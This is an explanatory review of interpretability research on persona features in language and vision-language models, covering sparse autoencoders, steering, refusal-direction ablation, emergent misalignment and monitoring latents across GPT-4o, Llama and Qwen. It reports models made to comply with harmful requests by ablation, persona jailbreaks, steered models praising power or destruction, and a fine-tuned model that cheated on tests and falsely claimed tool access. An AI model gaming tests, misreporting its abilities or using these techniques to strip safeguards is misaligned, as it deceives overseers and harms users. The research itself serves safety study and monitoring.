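# Persona features in language and vision-language models, and whether a safety-oriented persona is shared across model families

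## Persona features, sparse autoencoders and four kinds of agreement between models

A large language model can write as many different characters, such as a villain, a sarcastic friend or a careful adviser. Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, but a suitable prompt or a little further training can still bring out the others. Since 2025, several research groups have reported directions inside these models whose strength varies with the character the model is playing. Researchers usually call such a direction a persona feature.

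In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define "safety-oriented personas" as internal features marked by vigilance, caution and the refusal of harmful requests, and they claim to have shaped such personas in several models that take images as well as text. Even if several models each have something like this persona, it may not be the same in each. This matters for monitoring, because a monitor built around one model's persona can work on another model only if that model has a counterpart to track. Most of the evidence comes from models with 4 to 70 billion parameters whose developers publish the weights (open-weight models), and it may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

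### The residual stream and how to push on it

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and no layer overwrites it. Each one adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions:

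x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, works on the token's own vector. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns this total into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the total, a researcher can read it at any depth and can also add a vector of their own.

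Much interpretability research relies on the hypothesis that a property such as sarcasm, French, or the harmfulness of a request corresponds to a direction in this space. How far the vector extends along that direction would then measure how much of the property is present. The simplest way to find such a direction, called a difference of means, is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property, average the residual stream over each set, and subtract one average from the other.

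d = (mean over prompts with the property) − (mean over prompts without it)

Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in each of 13 chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a direction that governs refusal in every one. The method takes little compute, but d also includes any other average difference between the two sets. If the harmful prompts happen to be shorter, for example, d is partly a direction for short prompts.

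A direction may also be a mere trace that the rest of the network ignores. Steering tests whether it does anything. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Large values of α wreck the text, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, raise the strength only as far as the share of incoherent answers stays at or below 10%. Ablation removes the direction altogether. With d̂ for d scaled to length one, the rule is

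h′ = h − (d̂·h)d̂

so that h = (3, 2) with d̂ = (1, 0) becomes (0, 2). When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, their models declined harmless requests, and when they ablated it at every layer, the models complied with many harmful ones.

Ablation sets a model's activation along a direction to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If the activation is normally 5 on ordinary harmless text, setting it to 0 moves it as far from normal as setting it to 10 would. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the ablated vector is not guaranteed to end up at a meaningful location, and gives the example of Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a model that produced nonsense when a direction was ablated.

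### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A difference of means needs someone to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, which for a residual-stream vector x comes to

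z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E turns x into a much longer list z, the vectors b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder matrix D turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂. Each entry of z is a latent. A latent's activation is its value for the current token. Its decoder direction is its column in D, which is what the latent adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. To steer with a latent, a researcher uses that column as d.

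Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂. Without another constraint, the network could spread each activation over thousands of latents, and no single latent would mean much, so a sparsity rule makes it use few. The older rule adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z, which also shrinks every activation towards zero. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant in which the number of active latents varies between inputs, so that only a few are active for a token whose activations hold little information. For GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues set k to 64 in a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, so about 0.003% of the dictionary is active on any one token.

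A latent is part of the autoencoder, though, while a feature is what somebody takes the latent to represent, so a latent may not match the feature attributed to it. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the pretraining compute. They also note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with only one latent active at a time (k = 1) could reconstruct every activation perfectly and contain no structure at all. Labels can be wrong even when the latent is sound. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every use of "stop" still received a high automatic score. Two latents in different models could therefore easily share the label "safety warnings" and have little else in common.

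### Emergent misalignment and model diffing

Persona features drew attention because of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task becomes broadly harmful. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, and the model began to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Wang and colleagues also found the effect after training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Reinforcement learning produced it in a reasoning model, o3-mini. The usual measure is the misalignment rate, the share of answers that a judge model grades as both coherent and misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ask eight open-ended questions, sample 30 answers to each, and count an answer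 as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Their four open-weight models reached rates between about 17% and 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues use 44 questions and a different grader, so rates from the two papers are not directly comparable.

Why would insecure code make a model malicious in general? Wang and colleagues looked for the answer with model diffing. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, passed both sets of activations through one SAE, and averaged each latent over all tokens and prompts. The shift of latent i is

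Δᵢ = (mean activation in the misaligned model) − (mean activation in the comparison model)

They then ranked the latents by their shift, steered with the top ones to see which changed behaviour, and read the text that activated those latents most strongly. A single SAE can serve both models because a short round of fine-tuning leaves most of the internal directions unchanged.

The result depends heavily on the comparison model, as this example with invented numbers shows. One copy of a chat model is trained on harmful medical data and another on sound medical data. The table gives mean activations on the same prompts.

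| Latent fires on | Original | Sound training | Harmful training | Harmful − original | Harmful − sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villainous speech | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Medical vocabulary | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Refusal phrases | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Medical vocabulary ranks second when the harmfully trained model is compared with the original, though it has nothing to do with malice, and it almost disappears when the comparison is with the copy given sound training. Vetter and colleagues chose the sound copy as their reference for this reason, whereas Wang and colleagues used the original model. The refusal latent falls in both comparisons, which is what one would expect to see if harmful training suppresses a cautious character.

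Averages also hide how a latent's activation is spread across tokens. A latent that reaches 6 on one token in ten and 0 on the rest has the same mean as one that stays at 0.6 on all ten, although the first pattern looks like a response to particular words and the second like a response to a whole passage. A large shift in the mean also doesn't establish that a latent influences the model's behavior. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a latent's rank in the diff and the effect of steering with it. The evidence of influence therefore comes mainly from the steering step, which Wang and colleagues used to narrow 1,000 candidate latents to the ten that most strongly control misalignment.

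### A character, or something simpler

A latent whose activation rises whenever a model refuses a request for a bomb recipe could represent a "cautious character", but several simpler interpretations would also fit.

The latent could stand for a single trait, such as patience or bluntness, rather than a persona, which is a coherent set of traits. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by extracting vectors for 275 roles, such as jester or oracle, and for 240 traits. One of the paper's harmless questions to the models makes a good test case: "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" If steering with the latent produces the usual answer with more hedging, the latent stands for a trait. If the judgement of other people, the tone and the self-description all shift towards one recognisable character, a persona is the better reading. Wang and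 colleagues define a persona more loosely, as "a consistent behavioral, epistemic and/or stylistic quality", which would include a single trait. However, their "toxic persona" latent responds to one type of character across many subjects, so it meets a stricter standard than their definition.

The latent could also be a topic detector, which responds to what a text is about. To check, a researcher can show the model an encyclopedia article on explosives that contains no request, and then a passage in which a mountain guide talks a client out of a climb. A topic detector for weapons fires on the article, while a latent for a cautious character should fire on the passage about the guide. The kind of feature found also depends heavily on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) finds mostly procedural subjects such as "DIY" and "chemical reactions" among the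 top features at layer 9, and apologies and safety warnings at layer 31. A researcher will tend to find topics by looking only at early layers and phrasing by looking only at late ones.

A harm detector tracks whether a request is harmful, and a refusal direction tracks whether the model is about to refuse. The two usually occur together, and counting refusals can't distinguish them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the last token of the chat template that follows it. On Llama 3 8B, steering harmless requests with the harmfulness direction produced refusal rates of up to 94%, and steering them with the refusal direction produced rates of up to 100%.

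To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the experiments take a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and append a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering towards perceived harm should produce "Certainly", while steering towards declining should produce "No". The results roughly matched this prediction. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped answers to "Certainly", and steering along the refusal direction generally left "No" in place. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The experiments cover three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

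A latent whose only effect is to produce more refusals is weak evidence for a character. When Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga while adding the refusal direction, the model declined on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. A cautious character would list the benefits and perhaps add a warning for people with back problems. The number of refusals also depends on what counts as one. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that an ablation at layer 31 reduced formal refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 75%, but more than half of the responses that stopped being formal refusals were softer deflections.

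### Models that take images

A vision-language model (VLM) joins a language model to an image encoder. The encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors to the width of the language model's residual stream, and the language model processes them and the words of the question as a single sequence. Some models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, bring the image in through additional attention layers instead. In both designs, the language model generates the answer.

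It therefore makes sense to count a VLM in the same family as its language model, where a family is one developer's line of related models. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, for instance, counts here as a Mistral model, not a LLaVA model, which changes how many families support a claim. Training can also change only one part of a VLM. Yang and colleagues froze the image encoder and updated only the language model, so any new caution in their models comes from changes to the language model. Images may still trigger that caution less easily than text does. Yang and colleagues partly attribute the weaker safety behaviour of VLMs to a "modality gap" described in earlier work, in which image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space. A caution direction extracted from text prompts might respond poorly to a photograph of a weapon.

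### Four kinds of agreement

"The same in each model" can mean at least four things, and they differ a great deal in how hard they are to show.

Behavioural agreement means that the same treatment changes the outputs of several models in the same way. Emergent misalignment meets this definition in the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues also argue from behaviour. They fine-tune several VLMs on the same pictures and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. But this rate could fall in one model because it has become better at recognising harm, and in another because it simply declines more requests.

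Two models agree descriptively when their internal features fire on similar material or receive similar descriptions. Vetter and colleagues report that harmful fine-tuning amplifies features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation in all four of their models and suppresses features for refusal and assistant identity. A language model wrote many of the underlying explanations, and the researchers sorted them by hand, so the categories are broad, which makes agreement easier to find. Most chat models were trained on many apologies and safety warnings, so it would be surprising if their dictionaries had no latents for them.

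Causal agreement requires that steering with the supposed counterparts changes behaviour in the same way in each model. Arditi and colleagues found that adding a refusal direction increased refusals and ablating it reduced them in all 13 models they tested. But they extracted the direction separately in each model, so their result shows that every model has some direction with this effect, but not that these directions represent the same feature. Zhao and colleagues' result shows why the distinction matters. If a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in one model both produce refusals, a researcher who only counts refusals could match one model's harmfulness direction with another's refusal direction and report a shared feature. Testing several behaviours, including responses to the appended harm question, makes such a mismatch less likely.

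Representational agreement is the most demanding of the four kinds. It requires that a mapping learned from general data carry one model's feature into another model, where the feature has the same effect. Without such a mapping, the cosine similarity between the two models' feature directions is meaningless if the models were trained separately, as a two-dimensional example shows.

Suppose model A represents caution by the direction (1, 0) and formality by (0, 1), while model B represents caution by (0, 1) and formality by (−1, 0). The cosine between the two caution directions is 0, even though the models differ only by a rotation. Rotating all of model A by 90 degrees anticlockwise takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which gives model B. A sentence at (3, 1) in model A, with 3 units of caution and 1 of formality, is therefore at (−1, 3) in model B. Its value along B's caution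 direction is (−1 × 0) + (3 × 1) = 3, and its value along B's formality direction is (−1 × −1) + (3 × 0) = 1. Any later layer that reads these amounts gets the same numbers in both models, so the two models can behave identically. Cosine can also be high between unrelated features. If the direction (1, 0) stood for French in a model C, its cosine with A's caution direction would be 1.

Separately trained models start from different random weights, so the first coordinate of one doesn't correspond to the first coordinate of another. They often have different numbers of coordinates too. Judging by the dictionary sizes that Vetter and colleagues list, the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B is about 4,100 numbers wide and that of Gemma 3 27B about 5,350, so a raw cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Two fine-tuned versions of one model, however, start from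 the same weights and largely keep the same directions, which model diffing depends on.

To test representational agreement, an experimenter would run both models on the same ordinary text, collect the pairs of residual-stream vectors hA and hB, and fit a matrix M that makes M·hA as close as possible to hB. The experimenter would then steer model B with M·d, where d is model A's caution direction. The text has to be general because a mapping fitted to the caution directions themselves would match them perfectly whether or not the models agree. Some rotation carries any direction onto any other of equal length, so a mapping fitted this way could match caution with French just as well. A crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once with one dictionary for both, is another way to put the models in common coordinates.

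A simpler comparison needs no mapping between models. Rotation changes the coordinates of every vector but preserves the angles between vectors within a model. Lu and colleagues use this to compare Gemma, Qwen and Llama. For each model, they compute how closely every role vector aligns with that model's own main axes of variation, then correlate the resulting lists across models. This method is less vulnerable to loose labels than matching descriptions, because a high correlation requires hundreds of roles to fall into a similar order. However, the result depends on which roles are on the list, and the method doesn't produce a direction that could be transferred from one model to another and used for steering.

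## Misaligned persona features in GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen

The argument for a safety persona grew out of research on its opposite, the villainous and sarcastic characters that harmful fine-tuning can bring out. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found features for such characters in GPT-4o, and a smaller study from about the same time reported similar features in a Llama model and a Qwen model. Because the two studies cover three model families, they also give a first indication of whether persona features recur across families. Yang and colleagues draw on this work to argue that training can strengthen a cautious persona as well.

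### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the GPT-4o base model, which predicts text but has not been trained as an assistant. They used residual stream activations from the middle layer, collected over 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then ran the SAE, unchanged, on the chat version of GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They expected the representations that govern how a model generalises to form during pretraining, so an SAE trained on the base model should already have features for whatever fine-tuning activates.

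GPT-4o wrote most of the fine-tuning data. It produced 6,000 questions in each of eight domains and gave each question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. One question is about dashboard lights that flicker after a car has stood overnight. The correct answer names a weak battery or a failing alternator and recommends a mechanic, while the subtly wrong one blames condensation and tells the driver to wait for the next routine service. This advice is bad but not malicious, yet a copy of GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list of crimes. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

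Each latent is numbered by the rank of its average shift across nine misaligned models, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents at a strength of 0.4, meaning the added vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation at that layer. They then tested the 40 latents that produced the most misaligned answers at fifteen strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75, and kept the highest strength for each that stayed within their 10% limit on incoherence. The final list contains the ten latents that produced the most misalignment at that setting, and it includes none of the nine with the largest shifts.

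| Latent | Label | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic question-and-answer exchanges |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic accounts of the opposite of common sense |
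| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| #401 | Fiction and narration | Text of mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Fiction that plays down the importance of events |
| #269 | Scathing review | Hostile reviews of entertainment and experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Adding latent #10 to the original GPT-4o makes it give misaligned answers, so adding the latent is enough to cause them. Fine-tuned models could still be misaligned for some other reason, so Wang and colleagues also subtracted the latent from models fine-tuned on wrong advice or insecure code. Misalignment fell in both cases. Steering with the other nine latents can also increase or reduce misalignment.

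Six of the ten latents concern sarcasm, three directly and three more loosely. The decoder directions of these six are more similar than those of random pairs, but the latents are not duplicates. Many of the ten respond to long stretches of a document, and the tokens on which they peak often have no obvious connection to the label. We would expect this of a feature for a manner of speaking, since a single word rarely conveys sarcasm.

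Different latents also produce different kinds of bad behaviour. On a wider set of 179 prompts, steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but make no more factual errors, whereas steering with the sarcasm/satire latent did lead to factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice raised the activation of the satirical latents and led to more absurd answers, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice raised the understatement latent instead. No fine-tuned model behaved exactly like GPT-4o steered with any single latent, so the misaligned persona is probably a mixture of latents whose proportions depend on the training set.

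### The evidence for a "toxic persona"

The name of latent #10 rests on five observations:

1. In web text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters.
2. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), on the answers that jailbreaks produce, and on passages that users themselves describe as offensive.
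3. Among jailbreaks, it responds most to those that give the model a new character to play.
4. GPT-4o steered with it answers in the manner of a comically evil character.
5. The vocabulary tokens closest to its decoder direction include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". This comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's last step, the conversion of the residual stream into scores for each token, directly to the direction.

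The web text, conversations and tokens are all consistent with the latent simply detecting toxic or violent language. The comparison among jailbreaks is harder to explain that way. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and used o3-mini to separate jailbreaks that describe a transgressive persona in detail from those that use other methods, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. The latent's peak activation distinguished persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so 0.5 is chance. Length may explain part of the gap, because describing a character in detail takes many tokens, and the maximum activation tends to be higher over many tokens than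 over few.

The steered answers support the persona interpretation more directly. When asked to make a single wish, design a religion and choose a change to history, the steered model wrote about power over other people each time. If the feature only detected violence as a topic, steering with it would be unlikely to produce the same point of view on such different questions. There is also some support from outside the SAE. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers, the model's written reasoning mentioned characters other than ChatGPT more often, and in one example it described a "bad boy persona".

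Wang and colleagues propose that training on wrong advice about cars strengthens a villainous character because that character helps the model fit the training data. During pretraining, a model learns many characters, some of which are likely to give bad advice. If fine-tuning strengthens such a character, the wrong answers in the training data become more probable and the training loss falls. The character's other traits are strengthened too.

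They tested this by steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measuring how well it then predicted each dataset. The loss fell on all the incorrect advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. When used to classify data as good or bad, the change in loss reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82 out of 1 for single prompts and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000. Because the experiment changes only this one direction in the model, it shows that the character is useful for fitting bad advice, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning works only this way.

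### Detection and re-alignment

Among the models Wang and colleagues compared, the change in latent #10 separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones without error. With the best latents, models could be classified accurately from activations on a single evaluation prompt. However, the researchers had found these latents using misaligned models from the same set, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve.

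The tests on other models are more informative. In models trained on a mix of correct and incorrect examples, latent #10 had already risen substantially when 5% of the data was incorrect (300 of 6,000 examples), while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the data was incorrect for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also rose in a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation but was more deceptive than its baseline. For instance, it claimed to have answers that required tools it did not have.

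A monitor for latent #10 would not catch all misalignment. After training on some human-written datasets, GPT-4o gave answers that were both slightly incoherent and misaligned, but latent #10 was not very active. Wang and colleagues believe this is a separate phenomenon.

The ranking was also repeated on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, instead of the evaluation prompts, to check whether a researcher could have found the toxic persona latent without knowing what to look for. That latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 73rd, 45th and 47th, so someone reading through the top 100 would have seen all four. Two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000.

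Re-alignment took very little data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on 6,000 insecure coding answers on secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 steps of four examples each. The paper gives the total as 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

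These numbers cover only the main evaluation. Some of the wider set of behaviours did not return to their original level within 180 steps. After the health training, latent #10 also stayed above its original level, and this model was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on health advice seems to have suppressed the character without removing everything the model had learned.

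In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on how fast such recoveries are. They repeatedly misaligned and re-aligned models, and the apparently rapid re-alignment largely disappeared when they controlled for differences in response length. They studied LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, whereas Wang and colleagues updated all of GPT-4o's weights. The objection may therefore not fully apply to the GPT-4o result, but a re-alignment experiment should at least match the lengths of the answers it compares.

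### The latents that fall

If harmful fine-tuning suppresses a cautious persona, that persona should show up among the latents whose activation falls. Wang and colleagues' main analysis ranks only the latents whose activation rises. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) used the same SAE and method to study the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. An early version of this analysis had appeared in an appendix of the original paper.

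Several of these latents re-aligned the misaligned models when the researchers turned them back up. Of the ten that did so most strongly, five fire on explanations or advice and two on the answers in question-and-answer text. The other three fire on sad news, quotations in official announcements, and legal or financial documents. Many of them did little to misalign the original GPT-4o when subtracted from it. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, unlike the toxic and sarcastic latents, which drive misalignment when active.

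The latent with the largest fall, #-1, was also the best at re-aligning the misaligned models. Steering with it brought both the misalignment and incoherence scores below 1% in all of them. It fires more strongly than any other latent in the dictionary at the marker that opens each assistant message. Answers read as clear and practical when steered towards it, and as whimsical and abstract when steered away from it. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

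This is the closest thing in the GPT-4o work to a safety-oriented persona, but the resemblance is weak. The character that GPT-4o loses is mainly a sensible adviser, and none of the ten labels mentions refusal. The latent closest to refusal is one for planning advice, which OpenAI associates with risk assessment. The method could have missed a refusal feature, though. Pretraining text probably contains few refusals by an AI assistant, so an SAE trained on it may have no good latent for them. Many of the evaluation questions, such as one from a user who is bored, also give a model nothing to refuse.

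### The same search in Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, looked for such features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They did the work in May 2025 on a fellowship programme at Anthropic and stopped when they learned of the OpenAI study, so they present their results as initial. Their general approach matches that of the GPT-4o study, but most details differ.

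| | GPT-4o | Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Model used to train the SAE | Base model | Chat model |
| Training text | Pretraining text | About 70% pretraining text, 30% chat, 0.5% harmful fine-tuning examples |
| Training tokens | 136 billion | 500 million |
| Latents | 2.1 million | 131,072 |
| Harmful data behind the ranking | Nine datasets | Bad medical advice |
| Prompts for the comparison | 44 evaluation questions | Medical questions from the fine-tuning data |
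| Position | Average over tokens | Last token before the answer |
| Latents kept for steering | Top 1,000 | Top 200 in each layer |

Arditi and Chen also define the shift differently. They first subtract the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's, which gives a single vector δ. The score of latent i is the cosine between δ and the latent's decoder direction dᵢ:

sᵢ = (δ · dᵢ) / (|δ| |dᵢ|)

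This scoring doesn't use the encoder, so a latent can score highly without being active on any of the medical questions. The steering test used the 200 highest-scoring latents, about 0.15% of the dictionary.

This test uses 32 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether to return a lost wallet or keep the cash. The researchers steer with a latent at various strengths and record how much the probability of the misaligned option changes. The test takes little compute, but they point out that a latent that only makes the letter A more likely would also score well.

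Arditi and Chen had trained an SAE at every fourth layer, and in this test the latents with large effects clustered around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. They therefore continued with layer 11 of 32 in Llama and layer 15 of 28 in Qwen. They picked ten latents per model by hand from the top 200 at those layers, using steering scores and Claude's descriptions and relevance ratings. The table shortens Claude's descriptions.

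| Llama, layer 11 | Cosine | Qwen, layer 15 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive speech, often in role-play prompts | 0.134 | Sarcasm and mock enthusiasm | 0.141 |
| Tone of supposedly "uncensored" AI characters | 0.127 | Sarcastic or dismissive phrasing | 0.117 |
| Step-by-step instructions, especially harmful ones | 0.125 | Prejudice against marginalised groups | 0.101 |
| "Opposite" framing, including jailbreak personas | 0.119 | Mischievous characters | 0.094 |
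| Manipulation and deception | 0.104 | Graphic violence and cruelty | 0.087 |
| Abusive relationships | 0.090 | Fictional villains | 0.083 |
| Grandiose or supremacist language | 0.088 | Hopelessness and despair | 0.082 |
| Jailbreaks that ask for an evil character | 0.081 | Requests to praise harmful people or acts | 0.082 |
| Nonsense and absurdity | 0.080 | Climate-change denial | 0.081 |
| Scams and fraud | 0.079 | Code-injection attacks | 0.077 |

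The cosines are small. The square of a cosine is the share of δ's squared length that lies along that direction, about 2% for the highest value in the table. If the ten directions in each list were at right angles to one another, they would together account for about 11% of δ's squared length in Llama and 9% in Qwen. The lowest entries in both lists are only slightly above 0.07, which is roughly the cosine that the best of 131,072 random directions would reach by chance in spaces of this size. Real activations are not random, but the cosine alone is weak evidence for these entries, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the steering results.

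### How far the lists agree

Llama and Qwen overlap most clearly in latents for prejudiced or offensive speech. Four of Llama's ten latents have descriptions that mention jailbreaks or adversarial prompts, compared with none of Qwen's. Qwen has two latents for sarcasm, which Llama lacks, and others for cruelty, mischief and fictional villains, which come from stories more than from attempts to trick a chatbot. GPT-4o shares sarcasm with Qwen, and has many latents for it. Its toxic persona latent also responds to persona jailbreaks, like some of Llama's latents.

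So the descriptions agree only loosely. Each list contains several unpleasant characters, but a latent in one often has no obvious counterpart in the other. The differences are also weak evidence that the models themselves differ, because Arditi and Chen chose latents they found particularly interesting, at different relative depths, from separately trained SAEs. A sarcasm latent could well exist in Llama at another layer, or at layer 11 among the 190 they left out of the table. The lists also depend on where they measured activations. Llama's top latent fires just before an offensive quotation begins, and Arditi and Chen suspect they found it because they measured activations just before the model starts its answer.

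The SAE's training text may also matter. Arditi and Chen trained three more SAEs on layer 11 of Llama using other mixtures of text, and the one trained only on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment. Wang and colleagues also used only pretraining text and still found such latents, but their SAE had sixteen times as many latents and was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. A small SAE may therefore miss a persona that exists in the model.

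One of Qwen's latents may not be a safety feature, even though its description mentions refusals. Claude described it as detecting requests to glorify harmful people or acts, which trigger safety refusals. But its activation rose after harmful fine-tuning, which would be odd for a latent that makes the model refuse. It may respond to the harmful request itself, and the description may mention refusals only because they tend to follow such requests.

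Steering provides a little causal evidence that Llama and Qwen have similar misaligned persona features. The latent for evil jailbreak characters made Llama express a wish for mass destruction, and the cruelty latent made Qwen claim to enjoy other people's suffering. Both personas are malicious, but they are different characters. Qwen's answer also began with the standard disclaimer that it is not a real person and intends no harm, so steering had not fully replaced its usual assistant persona.

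To test whether the features contribute to misalignment in the fine-tuned models, Arditi and Chen set all ten to zero at the chosen layer in each model and sampled 64 answers to each of eight questions. They report that the misalignment rate dropped significantly, though not to zero, and that the answers stayed coherent. Ten of the 131,072 latents therefore account for a noticeable part of the misalignment in both models. Ablating ten others from the same top 200 would show how much of the drop is specific to the ones they picked.

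### Three seeds, one dictionary

All of these results came from a single fine-tuning run per model. After a reader asked about this, Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model with three random seeds and computed the top 200 latents for each run. In Llama, 145 latents appeared in all three lists, including all ten from the table. In Qwen, 158 latents appeared in all three lists, including five of the ten chosen latents, and nine of the ten appeared in at least two. Three random selections of 200 from 131,072 latents should have practically no overlap.

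A cutoff at 200 is arbitrary, and a latent can narrowly miss it. Arditi and Chen therefore also checked how many of the top 100 latents from one run appeared in the top 200 of another, and found that between 93% and 100% did.

The features are therefore stable within one model. All three Llama runs start from the same weights and use the same SAE, so latent 87027, which represents evil jailbreak characters, is the same direction in each run, and overlaps are simple to count. Qwen's SAE also has a latent 87027, but the shared number is a coincidence. Because latents can't be matched by number between the two models, the overlaps of 145 and 158 don't measure how many of Llama's features exist in Qwen. The check also didn't vary the SAE, which might divide the same activations differently if it were retrained.

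### Good advice also strengthens the features

Arditi and Chen also fine-tuned copies of the models on good medical advice. Many of the misalignment-related features rose in these copies too, though less than in the copies trained on bad advice, which surprised and confused the researchers. They had ranked the latents by comparison with the original model, so part of each latent's rise may come from medical training of any kind. Vetter and colleagues later avoided this problem by using a copy given sound training as the comparison.

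It is still unclear why fine-tuning on good advice would strengthen a villain feature at all. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features so strongly that any further fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression. In the comments, a researcher from the original emergent misalignment work suggested instead that narrow fine-tuning makes a model somewhat worse at everything, including identifying what an assistant is supposed to do.

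*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes the related proposal that harmful training damages the model's simulation of characters as well as shifting it towards dark ones. It reports that the model's answers become less consistent when the same question is repeated under the same persona. On either explanation, part of the rise would reflect a weakened assistant persona rather than a strengthened villainous one, which would also fit the fall of the assistant latent in GPT-4o.

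### Does every harmful dataset lead to the same direction?

Arditi and Chen used only medical advice, so their lists might have looked different with another harmful dataset. Soligo and colleagues addressed this question in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Soligo's team computed a difference of means by subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, and found that ablating the resulting direction made many differently misaligned models more aligned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that directions from different fine-tuning datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another. Because the fine-tuned copies share one starting model, this convergence across datasets doesn't show that different starting models share a direction.

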